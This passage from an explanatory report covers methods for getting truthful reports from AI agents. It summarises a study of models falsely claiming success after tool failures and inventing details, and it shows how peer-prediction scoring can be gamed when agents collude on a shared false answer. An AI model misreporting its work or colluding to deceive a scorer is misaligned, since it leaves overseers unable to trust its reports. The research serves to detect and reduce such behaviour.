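A principal can also change what a report must contain, without retraining the model. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed, 20 for each of five problems: information the agent couldn't retrieve, a missing attachment, a program that failed to run, a refused permission and out-of-date data.

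Each model received the user's request and a fixed record of the failure, and only had to write the reply. A fifth of the requests were neutral. The others mentioned an answer the user expected, stressed urgency, demanded a choice between options or asked the model to conceal the failure.

The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first asked only for an accurate and helpful reply. The second also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed or done, and to disclose the limitation. The third, an "evidence contract", required separate entries for the task's status, the evidence, the limitation and the next action.

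Six models answered every request twice under each set of instructions, which produced 3,600 replies. People then marked each reply for false success, which here means an unsupported claim that the task or some step had succeeded:

| Model | Basic instructions | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
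| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Under the basic instructions, 28.3% of replies contained invented details, such as a quotation from a file the model hadn't seen. That share fell to 14.3% with the request for transparency and 0.8% with the contract. The share of replies that the annotators judged useful rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and then 98.8%.

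The contract reduced false success by 21.9 percentage points compared with the basic instructions, with a 95% interval of 16.2 to 28.0. Zhu and colleagues treat the combined figures as descriptive because they added the Amazon, Llama and Ministral models after analysing the other three. The same pattern appeared in both groups of models.

The rate of false claims varied with the kind of request. In the three models tested first, 85% of replies to forced-choice requests falsely claimed success under the basic instructions. These requests made up a fifth of the tasks but produced about 60% of the false claims of success. Rates were close to zero for neutral requests, urgent requests and requests that mentioned an expected answer. The tasks also differed between these groups, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern fits Guo and colleagues' finding that agents concealed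 fewer failures when the required format left room to mention them.

Every task in the test involved a failure, so a model that always reported failure and suggested a sensible next step would score perfectly but be useless when its tools worked. The contract also changed the wording, rules and layout together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. As far as the reported method shows, only one person marked each reply, and the contract's layout could reveal to that person which instructions the model had received.

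An evidence contract takes so little effort that it can be tried immediately, but it doesn't guarantee that any entry is true. The models in this test saw an unmistakable error message, but an agent that skipped half the files in a long review could still write "complete" under status and list files it never opened under evidence. Separate entries would at least make the false claim easier to check against a log.

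### Scoring reports against other reports

*Peer prediction* rewards a report for helping to predict what other parties will say, so it doesn't require anyone to know the truth. It assumes that honest observations of the same thing are correlated.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. If A_s is the answer to be scored and A_t is the other model's answer, the score is

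log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t).

The score is positive if A_s made A_t easier to predict. Every model's answer is used in both roles, and the scores are summed. The expert receives a log score for its own predictions, which can be computed without an answer key because the other model's answer is visible.

Suppose two agents inspect programs, half of which have a bug, and each agent independently reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. Their honest reports agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An expert that knows this gives ln(0.68/0.5) ≈ 0.31 points when they agree and ln(0.32/0.5) ≈ −0.45 when they disagree. If the second agent is honest, the first one's options have these average scores:

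| First agent's strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.07 |
| Always report a bug | −0.07 |
| Report the opposite of what it found | −0.21 |

Honest reporting is therefore an agent's best response when the other agent is honest. But if both agents report the opposite of what they found, they still agree 68% of the time and earn the same 0.07 as two honest agents, so the score can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

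The agents could also agree to report "no bug" every time. If the expert accounted for this, it would predict the second report with certainty, and the score would fall to 0. But if its predictions still assumed independent, honest reports, both agents would get 0.31 points each time, more than four times what they would earn by reporting honestly.

Under the theorem that Qiu and colleagues use, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. The theorem assumes that the experts predict accurately and that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Other equilibria may still exist, including some with equal rewards.

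A second theorem allows for different beliefs if there are enough varied participants and experts, though the number required can be large. For a four-choice question where the two constants that limit how much beliefs vary add up to 2, it would take about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that nobody could gain more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum.

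Qiu and colleagues experimented on a model with 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful. Training it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. In another test, AI judges did worse than guessing when they evaluated deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction resisted deception better as the difference in size grew.

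The training used a fixed set of answers, so the models had little opportunity to adapt to the expert or settle on a shared false answer. Models trained repeatedly against the same expert might settle on one. They could also agree on a falsehood without coordinating, because models that learned from similar data often make the same mistakes. Peer prediction is designed to elicit honest reports of what each party believes, so it doesn't expose errors that all the parties share.

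### Where the truth comes from

Most of these methods require knowing the correct answer in at least some cases. RLCR needs questions with known answers, and impossible tasks provide a known answer by design. Peer prediction can score a report without a known answer, but a principal still needs some verified cases to check whether agreement between the parties indicates that their reports are accurate.

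A scoring rule can work even if the principal scores only a random sample of reports. If the principal scores 5% of reports and the rest earn nothing for accuracy, the agent still does best by stating the true probability, because it can't know which reports will be scored. Becker's rule, by contrast, requires a minimum audit rate to deter false claims.

However, other incentives to misreport have more influence when scoring is rare. If the principal checks a share s of reports and the agent also earns b times its stated probability, the agent's best report is p + b/(2s), where p is its chance of success. With b = 0.02, an agent with a 60% chance of success does best by stating 61% if the principal checks every report and 80% if it checks 5%. In the 5% case, multiplying the scores of checked reports by 20 restores the original incentive, but makes the rewards vary more and training noisier.

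The scoring rule also can't correct a mistaken grader. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts all its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. The judge accepts 80% of the answers, so the agent scores highest by stating 80% confidence. It learns to predict the judge's decisions accurately, but overstates its own success rate by 20 percentage points.

In health care, accuracy rewards are best suited to outcomes that leave independent evidence. Medicare could reward nursing homes for reporting falls that also appear in hospital bills, so that reporting a fall would bring a home some benefit as well as harming its rating. Medicare has no comparable evidence for many of the diagnoses that insurers submit. If it scored those diagnoses against medical records, it would reward insurers for matching records that their own doctors may have written.
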